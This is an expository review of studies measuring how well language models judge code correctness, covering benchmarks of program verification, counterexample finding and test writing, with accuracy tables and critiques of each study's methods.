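Finding out how often a real fact appears in a model's training data is almost impossible, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, two sizes from each of four families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cured real diseases such as malaria, to check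 whether the models had just learned to answer yes whenever the name appeared.

In all eight models, verification developed before generation. Verification could be well above chance while generation was still near zero. A gap between the raw percentages alone would prove little, because guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing when the model has to produce an invented name. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, although it never closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini.

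The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point.

A third experiment used training sentences rewritten to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Nothing in the training sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong. A test that showed the models only the new answers would not have revealed this.

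Davidson and colleagues also tested newer models on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 on low reasoning effort gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. If it had judged correctly for the games whose scores it could give and at random for the rest, it would have averaged 75%, so it seems to have recognized some scores that it couldn't produce. It is hard to say how many, because the 84% average depends on how plausible the wrong scores were. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully change the overall results.

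These findings needn't contradict the earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues point out that the paradox study tested a different kind of task, and they leave open why the two studies found opposite gaps. The trivia results in *Self-[In]Correct* are closer to theirs, but in that study the model had to reject its own mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong answer may well give it and then accept it, whereas someone else's wrong answer is often one it would never have given.

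### What was still unknown about code

None of these model studies tested whether a model could tell a correct program from a wrong one. The closest was a side experiment in which Jiang and colleagues had models revise code for readability. The models picked their revised version 53.3% of the time, and the revisions mostly made variable names longer.

The study of invented facts can't fill this gap, because its explanation depends on how often a model has seen a particular statement. A model judging a newly written program has never seen a statement that the program is correct. It might recognize a familiar algorithm or a common bug, but otherwise it has to work out what the program does. Davidson and colleagues put such tasks in a separate category, computational tasks, which they did not test.

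The paradox study gives conflicting hints about how well models can judge code. GPT-4 was good at checking exact constraints, and programs have exact requirements. But checking the position of a word only requires reading one sentence, while checking a program requires knowing whether it works on every valid input. A wrong program can also differ from a correct one by a single character, which makes it at least as hard to rule out as a summary with one name changed.

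Code makes a cleaner experiment possible. Researchers can have a model solve problems and judge other solutions to the same problems, use the same tests to score the programs it writes and to label the ones it judges, and take the wrong programs from models' real attempts. The paradox study compared only two language models. Researchers would need to run this experiment on many models to find out whether the better writers of code are also the better judges, as they were among the students.

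## Can language models tell correct programs from wrong ones?

In 2024, most language models that judged programs by reading them did only slightly better than guessing. By 2026, the best models were right about 95% of the time on easier contest problems and 80–91% of the time on harder ones, though they still accepted many programs whose faults appear only on unusual inputs. The studies used different programs and scoring, so their results can't be treated as a single trend.

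### Counterfeits in 2024

One of the earliest direct tests used counterfeits like Program B from the first section. Gu and colleagues had three families of open models write programs for HumanEval, for interview questions from the website LeetCode, and for ODEX, a collection of problems that use Python libraries. They then removed the programs that were too obviously wrong. For HumanEval, they kept a wrong program only if it passed at least 10% of a large set of tests. For LeetCode, they kept one only if it finished in time and gave a wrong answer. The ODEX filter was weaker, requiring only valid Python of under 500 characters.

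CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of programs correctly on HumanEval and ODEX, where guessing would score 50%, even when reasoning step by step before answering. GPT-4 scored about 80%. The three weaker models were clearly biased toward accepting programs, since they were right much more often about correct programs than about counterfeits. GPT-4 had no clear bias of this kind. These models are long out of date, but newer models make some of the same mistakes.

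In one problem, a program has to check that every opening bracket "<" in a string has a matching ">" after it. A counterfeit only checked that the string had equal numbers of each bracket, so it would wrongly accept "><". GPT-3.5 judged this program correct, yet when the researchers asked it to write the function itself, its answer took into account that the closing bracket has to come second. In another case, GPT-4 identified that a program ignored capital consonants, but accepted it on the assumption that capitals might not matter.

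Gu and colleagues also tested whether models could follow what a wrong program does. They showed a model a program and an input, without the problem statement, and asked for the output. Models did much worse on inputs where the counterfeit goes wrong than on inputs where it happens to be right. The weaker models frequently gave the output of a correct program instead, sometimes more often than the output the counterfeit really produces. GPT-4 made this mistake less often, but here is a case where it did:

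```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
    # ... the rest counts opening and closing brackets
```

Given "()", this function immediately returns False, because the string contains ")". GPT-4 reasoned that the condition didn't apply because the ")" came after a "(". The function's name and the rest of the code make its purpose obvious, and GPT-4 seems to have reasoned from that purpose instead of from the condition as written. A model that judges programs this way will miss errors that make a program behave differently from what was intended.

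Models were also bad at fixing counterfeits. When the prompt said only that a program was wrong, they usually produced a working version less often than when they wrote one from scratch. The best result was DeepSeek-Coder 33B's on HumanEval, where repair beat a fresh attempt on 35 of 81 problems. Gu and colleagues take the poor repair results as a sign that the models didn't understand what was wrong. That is probably part of the reason, but a faulty program in the prompt also gives a model something to copy.

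Surprisingly, there was almost no correlation across problems between how often a model solved a problem and how accurately it judged programs for it. A model that nearly always solved a problem was not necessarily good at judging other attempts at it. Skill at predicting programs' outputs and at repairing programs correlated only modestly with solving.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems because each problem had only ten programs to judge. A judge that is right 60% of the time will get between four and eight right on about 90% of problems by chance alone, and that much noise would hide a moderate correlation. Judges that are close to guessing also have little skill that could vary between problems. The result does show that being able to solve a problem didn't make these models reliable judges of programs written for it, but a better judge might show a stronger link between solving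 and judging.

### Kinds of failure, and functions from real projects

A judge that can only answer "correct" or "wrong" may be right for a bad reason. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead had the judge say whether a program is correct, gives a wrong answer, exceeds the time limit or fails in some other way. A program for the same-length problem that compares every pair of strings always gives the right answer, but on a list of 100,000 strings it may need about five billion comparisons and run out of time. To judge it properly, a model has to check its logic and estimate its speed. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 well-known models and found that even the strongest struggled.

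However, Deng and colleagues point out that the failure type an online judging system reports depends on the first test a program fails. If a program is too slow and also gives wrong answers, a model that correctly names the unreported fault gets no credit. Deng and colleagues therefore reduce their own judges' detailed verdicts to accepted or not accepted when they measure accuracy.

Contest problems also have unusually precise statements. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) used CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions, many of which depend on other code. Before testing any judges, they checked the benchmark's tests. For 59 of the 460 problems, the reference solution failed the tests. For another 27, the tests accepted a function that did nothing or only returned a fixed value such as zero.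 The researchers dropped all 86 problems.

Eight models then wrote functions for the remaining problems and judged each other's work, their own, and the human-written reference solutions. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo. Its verdicts on Java had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 with the test results. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.) On Python it was only 0.10. The verdicts themselves look like this:

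| GPT-4-turbo as judge | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% |
| Python | 46% | 35% |

On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong functions, these rates would give an accuracy of 61% for Java and 55.5% for Python, far below GPT-4's 80% on the counterfeits. GPT-4-turbo also leaned toward accepting Java functions and rejecting Python ones, so a judge's acceptance bias measured on one language may not hold for another.

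Part of the difference from the counterfeit results may come from the task descriptions. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of cases where the eight judges accepted a wrong function. They attributed 37% to bugs that the judge missed, 32% to the judge lacking information about code elsewhere in the project, and 27% to ambiguous requirements, which are more a flaw in the task description than in the judge. But the judges did no better when the researchers repeated the analysis on only the functions without outside dependencies, so missing context can't be the main problem. When the judges rejected correct functions, the most common reason (33%) was that they described faults that weren't there, such as the lack of a feature that the function had.

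The study also found that judges underrate human-written code and overrate code from models, and suggested that human code seems less natural to a model. The measure behind this claim is misleading. It is the share of functions the judge accepted minus the share that were correct. The researchers had kept only the correct human functions, so a judge could only underrate them or be exactly right. Many of the models' functions were wrong, which left plenty of room to overrate them.

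GPT-4-turbo may be less likely to accept a correct program if a human wrote it. It accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions, but 72% of all the correct ones. However, the human solutions cover every problem, including those that no model solved, so they may just be harder to judge.

In a final experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had accepted. For each one, they made a version with a small bug and a version that looked different but did the same thing, for example with a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent versions in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5 rejected about half.

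Nearly all the planted bugs were rejected but half of the wrong Java functions were accepted, most likely because planted bugs are easier to spot than the mistakes models make when they write code. A random change to a working program often looks out of place, whereas a model's own mistake usually fits the rest of its program. A test built from planted bugs may therefore overstate how well a judge will do in practice. Some of the rejections of equivalent versions may be ordinary variation between runs, which can't be ruled out because the unchanged functions were judged only once.

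### Thinking models as judges

By 2025 thinking models had become the best programmers among language models. *CodeJudgeBench* tested whether they were also better judges of code, using 26 judges and 5,352 pairs of answers. Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They had strong models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt each problem several times, ran the tests, and paired one passing program at random with one failing program. If all of a model's attempts passed or all failed, they dropped the problem for that model.

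This produced 2,103 pairs of programs. For another 2,409 pairs, the models received one of the failing programs with its error message and tried to repair it, and the judge had to pick the repair that worked. The last 840 pairs contain test cases. Each test case is an input with a predicted output, and the judge has to say which prediction is right. The instructions told general-purpose judges to write their own solution first and then compare the candidates with it. Here are some of the scores, where guessing gives 50%:

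| Judge | Thinking model | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
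| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |

Every model that didn't think at length averaged below 60%, including Self-Taught-70B, which its developers trained specifically as a judge and which is almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B. Jiang and colleagues attribute the thinking models' advantage to the way these models check their own work. This is plausible, but most of the thinking models were also newer, and the study didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

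Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. A judge that is right 75% of the time when the correct program comes first and 61% when it comes second would have a reported score of 68%, the average, even though its choice on some pairs depends only on position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favor the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

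These errors add up when a judge has to choose among several programs. In one experiment, a judge got credit for a correct program only if it preferred that program to every failing attempt at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42.5% of the time with its own. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs (72.9% and 72.4%), but scored 29.9% and 37.2% when comparing several of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs. Jiang and colleagues attribute AceReason's lower score to its sensitivity to the order of the programs.

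Other judges also had trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, so its own trouble with them doesn't show a particular weakness at spotting its own mistakes. Across 12 judges, accuracy averaged 79.5% on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influences the verdicts. But the two sets of pairs also come from different problems. A problem stays in a set only if the model that wrote the programs sometimes fails it, and stronger models fail on harder problems. Gu and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that counterfeits from strong and weak models were about equally hard to judge, and that models did no worse on their own.

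### One program at a time

A code reviewer usually has only one program to judge. Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5, and counted a pair as right if the correct program got the higher rating. In about half the pairs, the two programs got the same rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging suits code better, partly because a program is either correct or not, with no finer grades between. That reason seems odd, since a judge should be able to answer a yes-or-no question about a single program.

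Ties also make the pointwise scores look worse than they are. Qwen3-14B rated the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, lower in 7.6%, and the same in 46.9%. If a coin toss decided the ties, Qwen3-14B would be right 68.9% of the time, not far below its pairwise score of 72.4%, so comparison adds little for this judge. Other judges lost much more without comparison. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rated the wrong program higher more often than the correct one, although it scored 67.1% on the same task when it could compare them. A tie is still a failure in practice, because a judge that gives both programs a 5 has accepted a wrong program.

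Changing how much of the response judges saw had less effect on their accuracy. It averaged 71.4% when they saw the generator's whole response, including its explanation, 70.3% when they saw only the code, and 69.3% when they saw the code without comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the code alone, by a small margin. An explanation may help a judge follow a program, but it can also be wrong. In the version of *CodeJudgeBench* that Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026, misleading comments and changed variable names made every judge unstable.

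*DevBench* used a judge chosen partly for its score on this benchmark. The judge's ratings of code completions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, though the two differed widely in 11% of cases. The correlation is reassuring about the choice of judge, but the ratings were for relevance and helpfulness, and code can look relevant and helpful without being correct.

### Does training in coding make a better judge?

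Jiang and colleagues warn that skill at writing code doesn't necessarily carry over to judging it. They base this on earlier work and don't test it themselves, and they report no coding scores for their 26 judges. They could have tested it fairly easily, because the general-purpose judges wrote their own solutions before giving verdicts. Running those solutions against the tests would have shown how often each of these judges could solve the problem it was judging.

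DeepCoder-14B, a model trained specifically to write code, performs about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on the collection that the problems come from. As a judge it averaged 66.0%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size, averaged 71.2%. A model trained for coding can therefore be worse at judging programs than a general model. The study doesn't include results on how well Qwen3-14B writes code, so we can't tell whether the model that was better at writing code was worse at judging it.

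Comparing DeepCoder with its parent model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is more informative. The parent averaged 64.7% as a judge. Extra training in coding brought DeepCoder level with o3-mini as a programmer but came with a gain of only 1.3 points in judging. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which has the same parent, trained on mathematics first and then code, and it averaged 73.9%, a gain of 9.2 points. Both models trained on tasks they had to solve, not judge. So training in solving can improve judging a lot or hardly at all, and two models aren't enough to tell whether the mathematics made the difference.

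Jiang and colleagues assigned the benchmark's difficulty levels by counting how many of the strongest judges got each pair of programs right. Strong judges are therefore bound to score low on "hard" pairs, though the programming problems themselves might be quite easy to solve. QwQ-32B scored 99.1% on easy pairs, 89.7% on medium pairs and 49.3% on hard pairs, but this drop can't show whether judging gets harder as problems do.

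On the hard pairs of programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 41.8%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither was probably among the strongest judges, which were used to define the levels. If those judges' errors had been peculiar to them, these two models should have scored about 50%. Their lower scores suggest that many different models rate some wrong programs above the right ones, in which case adding more judges wouldn't help much.

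### Judges in 2026

Small, inexpensive models are still mediocre judges of whether code is correct. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted 23% of faulty programs and wrongly rejected 16% of correct ones, and no judge in the study had a kappa above 0.60. Adding examples of correct and incorrect programs to the prompt made the small judges catch more faulty programs but also reject more correct ones, so the examples seem to have made them more likely to reject programs in general, not better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

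Larger models have improved much more. Deng and colleagues tested several on their olympiad benchmark, USACO-Judge, which has 900 programs by five models and five human programmers for 39 problems. The researchers spread the wrong ones from programs that fail most of the official tests to near misses. They also used two older sets in which every program is faulty. In the "standard" set, the ordinary tests expose the fault. In the "hidden" set, the program had passed those tests, and its fault came to light only when another user of the site found an input that broke it. All the judges below worked without tools:

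| Judge | USACO-Judge, easier (accuracy) | USACO-Judge, harder (accuracy) | Standard faults (rejected) | Hidden faults (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rejecting everything* | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 64.6 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 90.7 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
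| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 75.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is a capable judge of the easier programs. Its score of 82.4% on the harder ones is less impressive, because two thirds of those programs are wrong, and rejecting every program would score about 67%. Claude's score is about halfway between that and 100%. The best score on the harder programs in the study was 90.8%.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected more of the programs with hidden faults than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but its scores on USACO-Judge show that this doesn't make it the better judge. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 75.7% of these faulty programs, all of which the official tests had accepted.

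Some models judge programs much better when they can run code in a sandbox. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview improved from 74.9% to 96.3% on the easier programs and from 68.7% to 77.6% on the harder ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 66.4% to 85.6% on the easier programs but hardly at all on the harder ones, perhaps because a sandbox is little help to a model that can't work out which inputs to try.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if a program has a particular property, such as always finishing, which is a narrower judgment than whether the whole program is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 98.3% of the cases where the property held and 92.0% of those where it didn't. Every model was right in at least 84% of the cases where the property held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations, another instance of acceptance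 bias. Violations were much harder to find in longer programs. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% of them in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, while its accuracy on properties that held stayed about the same.

The study also used a model to sort the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the judge never considered the unusual case that triggers the fault. In 27%, it found the bug but then explained it away, as GPT-4 did with the capital consonants in 2024. Some of the remaining errors therefore occur after the judge has done the hard work of finding the bug.

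### Recognizing hard problems instead of wrong programs

A judge can also get a good score without being able to tell correct programs from wrong ones. Suppose a test has ten easy problems, for which 90% of the programs are correct, and ten hard ones, for which 10% are, with the same number of programs for each problem. A judge that can tell from the problem statements which problems are easy could accept every program for those, reject all the others, and be 90% accurate without reading any of the programs.

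In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge their own programs with a single word and no reasoning. They used the models' output probabilities and internal states to predict whether each program was correct. Predictors trained on contest problems worked fairly well on practical programming tasks and vice versa, but this seems to be largely because they identified which problems the model tends to fail. The predictors had limited success at ranking different programs for the same problem.

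Campos and colleagues also tried to predict when a model's verdict would be right, which would let developers run tests only on the doubtful cases. For Qwen3-Coder, the best predictor used a small part of the model's internal state that controls its answer. When the programming language changed, this predictor was 9 percentage points more likely than the model's own confidence to rank a right verdict above a wrong one. The advantage didn't hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b or when the type of problem changed, so developers can't yet rely on such a signal to flag wrong verdicts.

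In CoderEval, the proportion of correct programs varies between problems, so a judge could improve its score by guessing which functions are hard to write. Gu and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and wrong programs for every problem, and the pairs in *CodeJudgeBench* also prevent it.

Judges that reason before answering can do well even when comparing programs written for the same problem. The trained judge in *JURIST* compares programs in pairs. On problems where DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had produced both passing and failing attempts, the judge picked a passing one 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice. On the hardest of these problems, it picked a passing one 95.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. Its gain over all problems is much smaller because every attempt passed on 63.4% of them.

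## Can models show where a program fails?

A counterexample is stronger evidence of judging skill than a bare verdict, because it can be checked and is much harder to guess. But a model can still find one by luck if the program fails often. Program B from the first section fails on every nonempty list whose strings all have different lengths, so a few made-up lists would probably include a counterexample even if the model never read the code. A good test therefore needs programs that fail only on unusual inputs.

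In early 2025, the best models could find failing inputs for fewer than one in ten such programs. Newer models have done much better, though on easier programs. The tests that models write still miss many faults and reject many correct programs.

### Breaking contest programs

The programming-contest website Codeforces lets people "hack" each other's submissions by finding inputs that break them. Sinha and colleagues used wrong submissions from the site to build a benchmark called REFUTE. They started with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025, then dropped 244 that were easy, allowed several right outputs, or required the program to interact with a grader. For each of the other 403, they chose one submission that gave wrong answers. They preferred submissions that had passed all the official tests until somebody hacked them, then those that had passed the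 most tests.

To exclude submissions that a lucky guess could break, they had a model write a random input generator from the problem statement alone and ran it for up to a minute. They removed the 58 submissions it broke, along with 21 whose authors had planted an obscure failure, perhaps as bait for hackers. Half of the remaining 324 had passed at least 17 tests before failing one.

The table shows how often four models found a valid input that broke the submission, next to an estimate of how many of the problems they could solve:

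| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Programs broken | Programs broken when shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

Ten chances to run code before answering helped DeepSeek-R1, which then broke 8.6% of the programs, but didn't help o3-mini.

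Sinha and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem. The figures for o3-mini seem to show this dramatically, but they aren't really comparable. Nobody had the models solve these problems. The researchers estimated the solving rate from each model's reported Codeforces rating, using the standard formula for a solver with rating r and a problem with rating p:

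$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(p-r)/400}}$$

o3-mini had a rating of 2130. The formula gives it a 50% chance on a problem with the same rating and a 9% chance on one rated 400 points higher. But a rating summarizes results on other problems, and o3-mini may have done better or worse on these.

The choice of submissions probably matters more. The solving estimate covers a fairly ordinary range of contest problems, while the programs to break are among the incorrect submissions that came closest to being correct. If the researchers had kept the 58 submissions that random inputs broke, and o3-mini had broken them all, its success rate would have been 22.5% instead of 8.6%.

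Producing a failing input also takes more than noticing a fault. DeepSeek-R1's inputs violated the problem's rules for 45 of the 324 submissions, though it may have correctly diagnosed some of those programs. In another experiment, models wrote a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, then searched for an input on which the simple solution and the submission gave different outputs. About 35% of these searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's own simple solution was wrong, so these errors mostly reflect skill at writing code rather than judging it.

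With a correct solution in the prompt, o3-mini broke only about two more of the 324 programs, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke fewer than they did without one. This result doesn't depend on the estimated solving rate. Even if o3-mini had solved every problem, it would probably have failed to break most of these programs by reading them. It would still have had to find an input on which two programs differ, which is the equivalence problem from the second section. A correct solution was more useful when a model could run it. DeepSeek-V3's random search broke 4.0% of the programs when it used the model's own simple solution and 15.1% when it used a correct one.

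This is good evidence that being able to solve a problem wasn't enough for these models to break a subtly wrong solution to it. It isn't evidence of a fivefold gap between the two skills, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no gap. We also don't know how people would compare. The two best models broke only about 4% of the submissions that people had hacked, but that comparison favors people because it includes only submissions that someone managed to break.

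### Better models and easier targets

A year later, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that searches for inputs that make a program fail. It can run the program on small inputs, do calculations in Python, and revise a failed attempt over several turns. Their benchmark, CodeHackerBench, draws on about 6,000 contest submissions that fail the official tests but pass the weaker tests in a public dataset. The agent made 64.8% of its target programs fail with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini, and 35.7% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

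The rise from 9% to 65% overstates the progress. REFUTE excluded programs whose only fault was being slow and programs that random inputs could break. CodeHackerBench counts a program as broken if it crashes or runs out of time, and one part of the agent specializes in very large or extreme inputs. The agent's tools don't seem to explain most of the difference, since removing any one of them lowered GPT-5-Mini's score by less than five points. But no model was tested on both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from programs that are easier to break.

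Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful. Turning off DeepSeek V3.2's thinking cut its success at breaking programs from 64.8% to 23.8%. CodeJudgeBench never compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so this result is stronger evidence than CodeJudgeBench's that long reasoning helps a model find faults. Turning off thinking also lowered the model's pass@1 at solving problems, but by less, from 81.6% to 59.7%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash were almost equal at solving (76.7% and 76.5%), but GPT-5-Mini was 16 points better at breaking programs.

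Those solving rates account for the new counterexamples that hacking produced. Some of the models' solutions had passed the dataset's tests but failed on these counterexamples, which lowered the solving rate by 1.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B without thinking.

### Writing tests before the fault exists

Software developers often write tests without having seen a faulty program, so they have to anticipate what could go wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications. Each agent wrote a full set of tests from each specification and, separately, built the application.

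To score the tests, the researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each application. Each mutant was a copy of the working application with a planted fault that violated a single requirement. The score is the share of mutants that the tests caught, ignoring any test that the original application failed.

| Model | Mutants caught by its tests | Its tests that the original passed | Reference tests that its own program passed |
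|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

This comparison is fairer than REFUTE's because the researchers measured building and testing on the same specifications. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. But the building and testing scores still aren't on the same scale. The researchers refined the mutants so that few of the reference tests would catch them, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one. Since the median application has 679 reference tests, a typical mutant passes more than 99% of them, while Claude Opus 5's programs passed 91.8%. By this measure, the mutants are better programs than the ones the models built.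 A set of tests could therefore miss half of these mutants and still catch many of the larger faults in the models' own programs.

The weakness was partly a lack of thoroughness. In one application, a search command accepts several files, and a mutant ignores the second. Opus caught the mutant by testing the command with two files, but Sol tested it with only one. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference set contains. Its score rose from 31.3% at the lowest reasoning effort tested to 46.5% at the highest. Access to the working application, which could have settled any doubts about the specification, barely changed Sol's score (37.7% without and 38.1% with).

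Other tests ran the right command but checked too little. One mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant passed.

Scores like these also depend heavily on how the researchers plant the faults. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, measured how often tests written by seven models detected mutants of real software. On average, the tests detected 71.0% of mutants made by conventional methods and 39.8% of more realistic ones made by an AI agent. The judges in Crupi and colleagues' study also did better on planted bugs than on other bugs.

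### Tests that reject correct programs

A set of tests can catch every fault by being so strict that it also rejects correct programs. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for checking model-written tests against only one correct implementation, since the tests may then require details that only that implementation has. *TestSuiteBench* has this limitation too.

Two other benchmarks from October 2026 include many correct solutions to each task. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write tests for 619 real software issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) by coding agents. About a third of the patches were correct. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution, for each of 222 tasks. Of these tasks, 47 involve changes to code, and the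 others involve calling software tools or working in simulated environments such as a bank or a shop.

| Study | Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
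| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |

These tests and checkers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, whereas judges that read programs often accept wrong ones. All 19 models in Yin and colleagues' main comparison were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. On the code tasks, the models' checkers accepted only 40.2% of correct changes on average.

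A likely reason is that one mistaken requirement in a checker can make every solution fail. In the records Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused 88–96% of the wrongful rejections. The benchmark's main score adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so rejecting everything scores zero. GPT-6 Astra scores about 62.

The software that runs the model also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result in the study, when it worked in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

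The agents could test their checkers before submitting them, but their trial solutions often shared the checker's mistake. In one task, a fix to the web framework Django, a checker rejected any change to files named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes. The agent's trial solution edited a different file, so the checker accepted it and the agent didn't notice the mistake. In other cases, the agent submitted a checker without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

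Lu and colleagues also report a much lower figure, the share of test suites that reproduced the original issue, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed this with only 9.2% of its suites. The standard is hard to meet because each task has about 133 patches. If suites judged each patch with 99% accuracy, independently of the others, only about a quarter of them would get every patch right.

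Some of the errors are debatable too. In one task about network addresses, the official tests check the order of the addresses, while GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignore the order but require an error when the setting is empty. The issue doesn't specify either behavior.

Practice writing tests may also help models fix programs. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on records of test-writing, favoring records whose tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. This roughly tripled the share of tasks on which its tests got everything right, and the model also got better at repairing software on three benchmarks. But the added records gave it more than twice as much training data as the baseline model, so some of the improvement may just come from more training.

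### Fixing a program without finding the fault

Repair seems like another way to test whether a model has found a fault. But a model that can solve the problem doesn't need to find it. One way to fix Program B is to replace its `zip(s, s)` line with this:

```python
    for a, b in ((x, y) for x in s for y in s if x != y):
```

The loop now compares different strings with each other. A model that didn't know what was wrong could instead ignore Program B and write Program A. Both answers pass the tests, but writing Program A only shows that the model can solve the problem. The better a model is at writing code, the more easily its repairs can hide that it is weak at judging code. Counterexamples avoid this problem because the model has to give an input on which the original program fails, and writing a different program doesn't provide one.

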